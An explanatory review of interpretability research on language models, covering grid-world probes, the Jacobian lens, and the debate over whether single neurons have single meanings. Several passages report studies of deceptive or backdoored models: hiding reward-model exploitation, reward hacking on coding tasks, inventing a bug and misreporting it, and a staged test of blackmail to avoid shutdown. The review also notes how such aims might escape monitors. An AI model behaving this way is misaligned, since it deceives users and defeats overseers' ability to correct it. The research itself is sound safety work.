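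One of Arghal and colleagues' own results supports this. They trained probes to predict how many steps the agent was from the goal, which doesn't require cell coordinates. Before the agent reasoned, the linear probe explained 42% of the variance and the nonlinear probe 40%. Afterward, they explained 47% and 36%. The nonlinear probe's average error was slightly smaller both times, at roughly three steps, but the large gap between the two kinds of probe was absent.

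### Do the moves fit the map?

If the model acts on the decoded map, its mistakes on the true grid should be reasonable moves on that map. Arghal and colleagues compared the model's moves with the best moves on both the true grid and the decoded one.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid | Moves optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
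| 7×7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9×9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11×11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13×13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15×15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map, as were 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid. The researchers conclude that a substantial share of the mistakes comes from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal.

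In the table, the true grid accounts for the model's moves at least as well as the decoded grid does at every size. On 7×7 grids, it does better by seven percentage points, so the model must often have acted on information that the probe missed. Many errors in the decoded map therefore probably come from the probe rather than the model.

Some mistakes would also fit the decoded map by luck. On open floor, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a random move has a good chance of being optimal on a slightly wrong map, while in a maze without loops only one move is optimal. The share of mistakes that fit the map fell from 88.4% in the grids with the fewest walls to 37.4% in the mazes, which is consistent with luck playing a part.

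### After the model has reasoned

The researchers also read the activations after the model had finished reasoning, just before it gave its answer. The map's accuracy had dropped from about 75% to 60%, and the agent and the goal had become harder to find.

The next move, however, was easier to decode after the agent had reasoned. To decode plans, Arghal and colleagues trained a small transformer on 3,000 runs. It reads three tokens and predicts the next ten moves at once, so it can't build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier guesses. The best version, with two layers, predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time after reasoning and 41.5% before, compared with 25% for guessing. The activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, but the decoder got all five right in only 7.3% of runs.

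A decoder this complex might work out a route by itself from a decoded map. The researchers argue against this because a four-layer version, which should be better at finding routes, did no better overall. But with only 3,000 training runs, the larger version may have overfitted.

Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's representations from the layout of the grid to the next move. That may be true of the tokens they read, but it doesn't mean the model has lost information about the layout. Because of the causal mask, the activations at the grid tokens don't change while the model reasons, so it can still use them at any point.

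The move is also more settled by then than the score of 66.5% suggests. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted the same model at many points in its reasoning and made it choose a move immediately. In the median case, its choice stopped changing about halfway through. At the last point they tested, the choice matched the final move in all 1,276 decisions. The decoder missed a third of the moves even though they were probably already decided. It likely missed them because the decision is in the reasoning text, where the model can read it when it answers.

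### Editing one layer changes nothing

To test whether any of this information controls the model's moves, Arghal and colleagues made pairs of 7×7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal. They kept the pairs in which the two grids required different moves and the model got both right. They then copied activations from one run to the other at one of four places: all the grid tokens, only the tokens of the altered cells, the tokens just before the reasoning, or the tokens just before the answer.

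Copying a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the move in 456 attempts, while copying all layers at once always changed it. In a control where the move was the same for both grids, the edit left the move unchanged in all 144 cases, so the edit did not simply disrupt the model.

In the convolutional maze network, by contrast, changing one activation was often enough to send the mouse somewhere else. The researchers conclude that the information behind the language model's move is spread over many layers. The all-layer edit adds little evidence for this, at least at the grid tokens. If the activations in every layer at every grid token come from the other run, all later tokens attend to the other grid, which amounts to changing the prompt.

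The failure of the single-layer edits is more informative. An edit at layer 7 carries forward at the same token, so the layers above it also use the altered value. But later tokens also read the grid in the first layers, before the edit, and may already have picked up the original position there. If the edit changes only the tokens for the altered cells, neighbouring tokens may also hold a copy of the original position.

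Such edits do affect some language models. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), a study of spatial reasoning, reports that patching in the middle layers reliably shifted the models' answers. The study used different tasks and models, so it doesn't contradict the result for GPT-OSS-20B, but it suggests that the result may depend on the set-up.

The model is much easier to steer through the text of its reasoning. Okcu and colleagues combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from another. On average, the model gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move that matched the borrowed reasoning, and 13% to 17% to its original move. Adding a single sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct often changed its move, and always did so when the model had assigned a probability below 70% to the move it would otherwise have made.

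Edits to the activations at the end of the reasoning had far less effect. A steering vector produced the intended move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than a random vector did. Replacing the activations of up to twelve tokens at the most effective layer produced it in 20.8% of cases.

Luo and colleagues found a similar gap between reading a model's representations and controlling its behavior. In their grids, a linear probe identified the best move in over 99% of GPT-OSS-20B's decisions, but the model chose that move in only about 62%. Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect. Steering worked better along a direction based on how activations change when a cell goes from free to blocked, and the agent then solved 64 of 100 test grids instead of 58. Averaged activations similarly worked better than probe directions in the Manhattan taxi model.

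### Which token to read

A transformer doesn't need to gather the whole grid in one place, because each later token can attend directly to any cell. The last token before the reasoning only has to predict its first word, so it is surprising that the template tokens contain as much of the map as they do. A clearer version may exist at the cell tokens, which neither probe used.

One result from Okcu and colleagues suggests that the probes miss available information. When they asked the model directly whether the squares next to the agent were walls, it answered correctly every time in 15 test positions. Probes on the last tokens before reasoning were right 73% to 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The researchers caution that the question starts a separate run, in which the model may retrieve information it did not use for its original decision.

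Probing the cell tokens takes some care because the input already contains part of the answer. A probe could easily identify the goal's token from the letter G alone, which would show nothing about what the model had computed. A better probe would predict the goal's row and column from that token, since the letter doesn't give its position. Training the probe on some grid widths and testing it on others would help rule out a shortcut based on the token's place in the text.

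Researchers could also probe the open cells for the direction of the next step towards the goal, like the arrows in the Sokoban network. In the example grid, the cells to the left of G and in the row above it come before G in the text, so the causal mask prevents their activations from containing information about where G is. Printing the grid twice would solve this, because every cell in the second copy can draw on the whole of the first.

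If linear probes succeeded there, the next step would be to edit the representations they read. Edits to single layers have failed and edits to all layers at once prove little, so it would be more useful to edit a range of layers, such as 0 to 7 or 8 to 15. Blocking later tokens from attending to the goal's token, a few layers at a time, would also show in which layers they pick up the goal's location. If each cell had a readable direction and editing it redirected the agent, GPT-OSS-20B would look much more like the chess network. If linear probes failed even with separate weights for each cell, and only a nonlinear probe worked, the case for opaque storage would be far stronger than it is now.

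Neither later study of GPT-OSS-20B has run this test. Okcu and colleagues again read the last three tokens before and after reasoning, and used a single 9×9 grid in which the goal never moved. Luo and colleagues read the final prompt token.

*From Text to Space* (Martorell, 2025) averaged the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, over all input tokens, including those that describe the grid. A linear model could predict the positions of the agent and the goal from these averages better than chance on 5×5 grids without walls. But a predictor trained on one text format for the grid mostly failed on others, so it may have detected the wording as much as an internal map of the grid. Silencing 286 units that predicted correct moves in all six formats lowered the agent's success rate only from 59% to 55%.

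*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) uses a method even better suited to studying the grid agent. It probes the tokens that name places in a random walk over a grid, then removes the directions that carry the layout to test whether the model uses them. Researchers applying this method to GPT-OSS-20B could build on the code, trained probes and recorded runs that Arghal and colleagues have published.

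## Reading aims that have no location in language models

A probe can predict the coordinates of a goal square, but most of a language model's aims, such as pleasing whoever grades an answer or hiding a mistake from the user, have no location. Researchers can still look for these aims in the residual stream because a language model's architecture links directions in that stream to words.

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this text for signs of misbehaviour. These checks may be getting less reliable. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. His team at Anthropic has therefore given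 more priority to methods that inspect a model's activations directly.

### A direction for every word

After the last layer, a language model multiplies its final vector by an output matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. A word's score is the dot product of its row with the vector, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The rows are the same at every position and in every text, so each word has a fixed direction in the final residual stream. Leela computes its output for each chess move from the tokens of two squares, so it is useful for the network to keep information about the move there. It is similarly useful for a language model to keep information about a word along that word's direction.

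Rotating the residual stream changes its individual numbers, but every word keeps its score if the output matrix is adjusted to match. The vocabulary therefore works like a coordinate system whose axes are named by words. Unlike an ordinary coordinate system, it has more axes than dimensions, so the axes overlap and the same vector can be written as many different mixtures of words.

The *logit lens*, an older technique, applies the output matrix to a vector from a middle layer, as though the model stopped there. Sandmann and colleagues did much the same with Leela's output stage. The method works well in late layers, where the vector is close to its final form, but earlier layers may store the same concept in a different direction.

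### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) correct for this change of direction. Their *Jacobian lens* measures which words an activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write, now or later.

They start by running the model on a text and calculating how a tiny change to each number in a middle-layer vector would change each number in the final vectors at the same position and all later ones. The resulting table of rates of change is called a Jacobian. If raising the third number by 0.01 raises the first number of the final vector by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. They then average these tables over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

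J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

This gives one matrix J for each layer. To read an activation h, they compute

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling before its output. The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the researchers look at the words at the top. With J set to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, the formula becomes the logit lens.

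Suppose a model has a residual stream of only two numbers, and its output matrix gives "reward" the row (1, 0) and "recipe" the row (0, 1). A middle layer contains the vector (0, 3). The logit lens scores "recipe" at 3 and "reward" at 0. If the later layers swap the two numbers on average, J turns (0, 3) into (3, 0), and the Jacobian lens scores "reward" at 3 and "recipe" at 0. Without the rescaling, these scores give "reward" a probability of 95%.

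The averaging matters because a single text would mix the model's general readiness to write a word with how it uses the concept in that text. Averaging across texts keeps mostly the general readiness.

In one comparison, a model had to infer that a question was about Mars and then give the planet's colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens showed meaningless fragments until later layers, where "Mars" and "red" appeared. The *tuned lens*, which uses a matrix for each layer trained to predict the model's final output, showed "red" from early on and mostly skipped "Mars". It therefore predicts the answer well but is a poor guide to the steps leading to it.

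### Swapping one word for another

A readable word could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of each of two words' directions an activation contained, then swapped the two amounts. One prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The lens showed "spider", which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5, and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

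The researchers also built vectors for the unspoken concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over many prompts. They split each vector into a part that a mixture of 25 word directions could reproduce, and a remainder. The first part typically made up 10% to 15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder worked in 28%, and in 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the word directions in later layers. So the part that people can read is small, but the model relies on it for this kind of reasoning.

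Plans appear in the same form. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned word also affected the word before it. The planned word, like an arrow on the Sokoban agent's board, represents a future action but not the reason for that action.

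Another test comes closer to showing which of two strategies the model has selected. The prompt gave a history of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. It told the model to consider whether to repeat or switch. Although the prompt named both strategies, only the appropriate one appeared strongly in the lens. Swapping the directions for the two strategies reversed the model's choice in both the happy and sad cases.

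Anthropic invited outside experts to review the work and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replicated the core findings with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. They used Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with downloadable weights, and a lens averaged over only 25 texts. Their replication is the most important check on the results because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations.

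Nanda also considered a simpler explanation for the swaps, that the direction for "France" might overlap with the one for "Paris", so swapping the country would directly change the answer about its capital. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which counts against this explanation. But on some of the Qwen prompts he looked at, the two swaps worked about equally well. He still finds the overall evidence for a shared internal workspace persuasive.

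### Two models with planted aims

Gurnee and colleagues then tried the lens on two models that other Anthropic researchers had trained to misbehave in known ways.

The first model had learned that reward models, the networks that score answers during training, have biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. It catered to these biases and concealed this from users. The researchers gave it neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touched on a bias ("Give me a recipe for banana bread") and prompts about itself ("Tell me about yourself"). At the start of each reply, they checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 words in the middle layers. Both words appeared consistently for all three kinds of prompt, most often when the prompt touched on a bias. In a comparison model without the planted aim, neither word appeared on any prompt. With the logit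 lens, neither word appeared even in the misaligned model.

The second model had learned to cheat on coding tasks by exploiting flaws in how they were graded. Gurnee and colleagues compared three successive stages of its training with a clean baseline, using 40 ordinary coding requests. Half the requests asked for a function for the user's own system, and half showed a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" were among the top ten words in the middle layers. The table gives the results at the first word of the reply, which they set to "I".

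| Version of the model | Deception-related words |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Essentially none |
| After reading invented documents about cheating | Many |
| After reinforcement learning on coding tasks | Most |
| After safety training | Fewer again |

On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens found no such words in any version. The researchers say this fits a misalignment specific to coding. That is true of the last version, which behaved well in ordinary conversations but not always on coding tasks. But the version before it had become misaligned more broadly, so either these prompts didn't bring out its misalignment or the lens missed it.

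Nanda was very impressed by the first audit because finding the hidden aim had been hard work for many researchers. He was less impressed by the second because he suspects this kind of broad misalignment has a strong linear direction that is easy to detect anyway.

### A goal, a topic or a judgement

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, presents the words in the second audit as evidence of the model's malicious goal. The training stages give reason for more caution, because many of the words already appeared when the model had only read about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it. At that stage, they could have reflected a topic the model had learned to associate with coding. But they were most frequent when the reply began with "I", which suggests a link with how the model represents itself.

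The same question applies to the first audit. Multiplying 17 by 23 has nothing to do with reward, so the topic can't have come from the prompt. But Nanda warns that training a model on a narrow subject can make it think about that subject all the time. The word "reward" might then reflect a topic that is always present and has little to do with what the model is trying to achieve.

A single word can also mean quite different things in different audits, as "fake" does here:

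| What the model was doing | What "fake" probably referred to |
|---|---|
| Reading emails in a staged test | The test |
| Reading fabricated search results | The results |
| Adding an invented bug to a program after failing to find a real one | Its own action |
| Starting to answer an ordinary coding request, after training to cheat | Unclear |

The first two are judgements about the input, and the third describes something the model was about to do. These interpretations come from the surrounding text, because the lens gives only the word.

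In the staged test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "leverage", "threat" and "survival" as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. Gurnee and colleagues then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments related to testing and fiction. The share of runs in which the model wrote that it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

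Judgements can therefore affect behaviour as much as aims do. The edit left "survival" and "leverage" alone, so we can't tell from it whether those words represented an aim of the model or its understanding of a story about blackmail. Nanda adds that the edit may work partly by stopping the model from writing words like "test" in its reasoning, which can affect everything it writes afterwards. He still expects some of the effect to be real.

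Other surfaced words seem to have no effect on what the model does. Gurnee and colleagues made Sonnet 4.5 begin its answer by choosing an option it had earlier rejected, such as keeping food cheap over improving animal welfare. Right after the choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. The model still argued for the option in 88% of cases, so "BUT" usually did not mean that it was about to change course.

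The best evidence that words in the lens can represent something like an aim comes from a training experiment on Haiku 4.5. The researchers interrupted the model during tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it only to give reflections based on ethical principles, not on how it did the tasks. They then tested it, without asking it to reflect, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a bug and invented one. The model had to write a progress report, which a second model scored from 0 (admitting the invention) to 1 (presenting the bug as real).

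| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Ethics-related words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |

After training, words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" appeared in the lens more often while the model read the transcripts. Removing the directions of 176 such words took away most of the improvement but left the original model's score unchanged. In a second test, the system prompt told the model to deceive the user. Training lowered the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and removing the directions of 63 words raised it to 0.23. The same edit raised the original model's score from 0.38 to 0.48, so the words' effect on deception isn't purely a product of the training.

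Removing these words changes what the model does, so they belong to a goal representation. But honesty is a standard for the model's actions, not a target it has to reach. The edit also removes many words at once, and the scores depend on what the model writes, so some of the effect may come from making honest wording less likely.

A similar edit could help settle what "reward" means in the first audit. Researchers could remove the representations of "reward" and "bias" from the activations while the model writes a recipe. If the model stopped adding chocolate, those representations would be part of what drives the behaviour. If it kept adding chocolate and only got worse at answering questions about reward models, they would encode a topic rather than a goal. The reader who doubted that the maze network's channel 55 was a motivation could still object that the edit had removed a belief about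 what graders like. To answer that objection, researchers would need to check whether the lens shows the same words in a model that knows about the biases but has no goal of exploiting them.

### Concepts without a word and aims without a trace

The lens can only show concepts that a single token can express. "Prompt injection", an attempt to manipulate a model through text it reads, appears as two separate words that someone has to put together. Nanda suspects that reward hacking is hard to detect for the same reason, since "reward" alone is ambiguous.

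The list also leaves out how the concepts relate. Patrick Butlin and three co-authors, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, point out in the invited commentary that a model may represent a dog differently when the dog acts than when something happens to it. This difference is crucial for an aim, because "blackmail" and "executive" could describe either a plan to blackmail the executive or a warning that someone else might.

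*Natural language autoencoders* describe activations in ordinary text rather than single words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a language model to write the description and another to rebuild the activation from it. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions showed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when its output didn't mention this. A full sentence can express who intends to do what, but Gurnee and colleagues caution that this kind of method takes far more computation and is more likely to describe things that aren't in the activation.

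The Jacobian lens also produces mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. The model may not yet have formed any concepts it could put into words, or it may have formed some that the lens can't read. Gurnee and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation by feeding the model blends of two country names. In early layers, the activation changed gradually with the proportions of the blend. From about the layer where the lens's output becomes readable, the activation jumped to one country or the other. The researchers measured this without using the lens.

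The lens itself is probably also part of the problem. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in the sample texts contribute very noisy Jacobians to the average. They group similar activations, calculate a separate matrix for each group and combine the matrices with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad ones. The new lens finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

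A better lens would still leave most of the activity unread. Even in the middle layers, the roughly 25 word directions typically active at once account for less than a tenth of the variance. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists whose theory of consciousness inspired the study, note in the commentary that many of these words are redundant, so they represent fewer separate ideas.

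Much of the rest handles routine work. When Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whether the model had to name the language or just continue the text. Swapping it for "French" changed the answer when the model had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it, but when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at the right width although no number appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked the model for the number of characters in a line, the count appeared in the lens, and swapping it changed the answer.

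An aim could become routine in the same way. A model that has only recently learned to flatter its graders might still represent "reward" in a form that the lens can read. After enough training, it might flatter them as automatically as it breaks a line, with no such word for a monitor to find. Gurnee and colleagues consider this possible, so they don't regard the lens as sufficient for monitoring a model's alignment.

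## Whether single neurons have single meanings

The Jacobian lens reads directions in the residual stream because no single number there has a special role. Channels in a convolutional network and neurons in a transformer's MLPs are privileged axes, so each could have its own meaning. Channel 55 in the maze network seems to have one. But Mini and colleagues picked their eleven channels out of 128 because a person could interpret them, so those channels are little evidence about the other 117.

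Results are mixed for two agents that researchers examined more completely. In the Sokoban network, only about half of the channels have a fairly specific label. In the Heist network, the channels that best distinguish between objects respond to all of them.

### Why a network might overlap its features

For years, the leading explanation for neurons that respond to unrelated things was superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes this view and the toy models behind it. These tiny networks must compress many features into a few numbers and then recover them, and they learn to let features overlap when each feature is rarely active.

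Suppose a network has two numbers in which to store three features:

| Active feature | Stored numbers |
|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) |
| Car | (−0.5, 0.87) |
| Boat | (−0.5, −0.87) |

To read a feature, the network takes the dot product of the stored numbers with that feature's row and replaces negative results with zero. If only a cat is present, the result is 1 for "cat" and −0.5 for the other two features, which becomes 0, so the network recovers all three features perfectly. If a cat and a car are both present, the stored numbers add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features come out as 0.5 instead of 1.

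If cats, cars and boats each appear independently in 1% of images, two or more appear together in only about 0.03% of them. A network that used one number for cats and another for cars, and ignored boats, would be wrong in 1% of images, so overlapping the three features is much better. If each feature appeared in half of all images, both schemes would be wrong half the time, and overlapping would have no advantage.

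Overlap makes individual numbers hard to interpret. Here, the first number is −0.5 for both cars and boats, so it can't distinguish them. Many other overlaps would work equally well, so the fact that two things share a neuron would reveal almost nothing about how the network uses them. Researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the features, and Bricken and colleagues used them to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer.

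### Rebuilding InceptionV1

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best evidence for superposition. He works at the interpretability company Goodfire and had helped produce some of that evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier with a well-known neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers had found almost no neurons that were easy to interpret in the network's last layer.

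Cammarata argues that architecture determines how easy neurons are to interpret. He trained versions of the network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, and reports that 99% to 100% of their last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. He thinks architectural problems made the original's later layers overflow, and weak tools made them look even messier.

Designers had introduced these improvements to help deep layers learn. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), an account of the essay on the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern design with a readable last layer. ConvNeXt has residual connections, which InceptionV1 lacks. Without them, any earlier information that a late layer uses must pass through every layer in between and take up neurons there, which may be one cause of the overflow. The maze network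 also has residual blocks, so its readable channels would fit this explanation.

Training methods may also have contributed. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes messy features even in an early layer and suggests that the training signal didn't reach the early layers well. It notes that the network predates batch normalization, which rescales activations during training, and Adam, a method for updating weights. Adam isn't part of the architecture, so if the newer versions used it or something similar, better training could explain some of the improvement.

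Better tools probably explain another part, because according to Leiphone the original InceptionV1 also looks much more readable with them. But they are unlikely to explain everything, because when Cammarata retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. This is the essay's most useful comparison for separating the effect of the design from that of the tools.

### How to judge a neuron

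The percentages depend on what counts as easy to interpret. *Feature visualization*, a common tool, generates an image that excites a neuron as strongly as possible. Leiphone explains that older versions often drifted towards cats and dogs, which are very common in the training images, and left traces of fur or whiskers. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real images activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it. They concluded that the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. Pointed fox faces and jets of flame excite it, and round objects suppress it.

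Almost any two objects have something in common, so a label found by comparing cats with cars is not very convincing by itself. The flames and round objects make it more convincing because they weren't part of the original comparison. A stricter test would be to write down the label first and then use it to predict how the neuron responds to new images.

Neurons that match human concepts are also easier to find in an image classifier's last layer, because that layer feeds directly into scores for categories that people have named, such as breeds of dog. The maze network outputs a choice of move, so people can read a direction in its last convolutional layer rather than a target.

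### What happens when neurons run short

Superposition is thought to result from a shortage of neurons, so Cammarata varied the size of his networks by a factor of 300. He found them broadly legible at every size. The smaller networks used one neuron for many kinds of car, while the larger ones used several neurons for specific cars.

Leiphone describes a harsher test on layer 3b of InceptionV1, which signals can't bypass through a residual connection. Cammarata cut the layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. The ten neurons were still interpretable but responded to a broader range of features. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

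These results count against the idea that networks start to combine unrelated things as soon as they run short of neurons. But the toy models predict overlap mainly for rare features, and curves are common in photographs. Reducing the number of neurons in a layer that detects many rare objects would be a harder test.

Even a broad neuron with a single meaning may reveal little about an agent's goal. The shared channels in the Heist network, for example, might mean "something to collect", which doesn't identify the agent's target.

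In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton took a more favourable view of sparse autoencoders after using them on the network's early layers. They revealed curve detectors that nobody had seen in the individual neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons (which respond to several apparently unrelated things) into cleaner features. But according to Leiphone, Cammarata found that autoencoder features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons. Gorton's extra curve detectors could also appear without superposition, if the autoencoder divided one broad curve neuron into finer angles. The polysemantic neurons are a better test of superposition, but only if the resulting features are really unrelated.

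### Counting meanings in language models

In many current language models, a neuron computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, a gate and a second value, and multiplies them. It then scales a fixed output vector w by this product and adds the result to the stream. With a gate of 2, a value of 3 adds 6w and a value of −3 adds −6w, ignoring a function that smooths the gate. Cammarata calls the positive and negative sides of a neuron its *poles* and counts them separately.

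In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an automated project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. The models and tools have changed since then, so the two figures don't show how much more readable neurons have become.

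Counting poles also makes neurons look simpler, because a neuron with two unrelated roles can count as two poles with one role each. If the poles were independent, both would have one main role in about 81% of neurons, and those two roles could still be different.

Cammarata warns that the numbers depend on how far one looks into weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. He considers the score a rough indication of how clean a network is and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

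He argues that most of the remaining mixtures come from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually starts to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". So the mixture isn't arbitrary, but someone monitoring a model can't tell which meaning is active just from knowing how the two came to share a neuron.

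Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests such descriptions more strictly. The researchers group the circuits that activate a neuron into *modes*, so that a neuron can have one mode, mostly one, or several. They also test whether a written description helps predict the neuron's activity. They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and can be described concisely. One neuron has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes, perhaps because "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado".

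*Sparse* here means that only a few neurons matter for each token. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, called experts. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. They did not change the one expert that is always active. The model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

That result comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Goodfire's work, measured what share of their neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But larger models have far more neurons, so the number needed for each token rose about twentyfold, and a person trying to follow the computation has many more neurons to read.

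### The same neuron from its other end

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and used the neurons to trace the circuits behind a model's answers. Their method relies on gradients. The simplest gradient-based method multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the output changes with it. A neuron with an activation of 3 and a rate of 0.5 contributes 1.5, while one with an activation of 10 and a rate of 0 contributes nothing.

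Arora and colleagues' result is a good reason to start with the neurons, since an autoencoder requires extra training and reproduces the network only approximately. But a circuit can consist of few neurons without each of them having a single meaning.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, came closer to measuring meaning by looking at what neurons add to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and John the evangelist, the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs have almost nothing in common, and an automated description of them doesn't mention the name.

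A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these generally represented concepts related to the fact.

Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the Jacobian lens, so their result mainly concerns concepts that the lens can express as words. The same word can also have different meanings, as with the two Johns, who are different people. The 1% figure is therefore strong evidence against arbitrary mixtures in neurons' outputs, but weaker evidence that each neuron represents one thing in the world.

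Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons of a well-trained model that uses most of its capacity. She argues that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and that the stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, has 14,336 MLP neurons in each of its 32 layers, and all of them write to the same stream of 4,096 numbers. If she is right, researchers could often read neurons one at a time but would still need probes for the stream.

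### What the critics dispute

MIT Technology Review covered the reaction to Cammarata's essay, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes that coverage. According to the summary, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and he thinks the essay gives people outside the field an unrealistic picture of it. Neel Nanda objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

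Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right because labelling neurons is different from explaining what they compute together. A researcher might correctly label one neuron "Colorado" and another "capital city" without knowing how the model arrives at Denver. The objection that the essay is a hunch is somewhat weaker than it was in October, because the Goodfire paper and the Anthropic posts added measurements in November. Those measurements are much stronger evidence that individual neurons are readable than that the network as a whole is.

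### Concepts, trained behaviours and goals

None of these studies has found a representation of a goal. The neurons Cammarata describes detect shapes, objects and topics, and most of those Shone and Dunlap describe contribute words or facts. A neuron for "money" could be active while a model plans to steal money, warns against theft or adds up a bill.

The closest result is in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looks for behaviours that other people had deliberately trained into models. Some of the models had backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a particular trigger appears. Others showed *emergent misalignment*, where training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely. A third group had picked up traits through *subliminal learning*, from another model's outputs that seemed unrelated to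 those traits.

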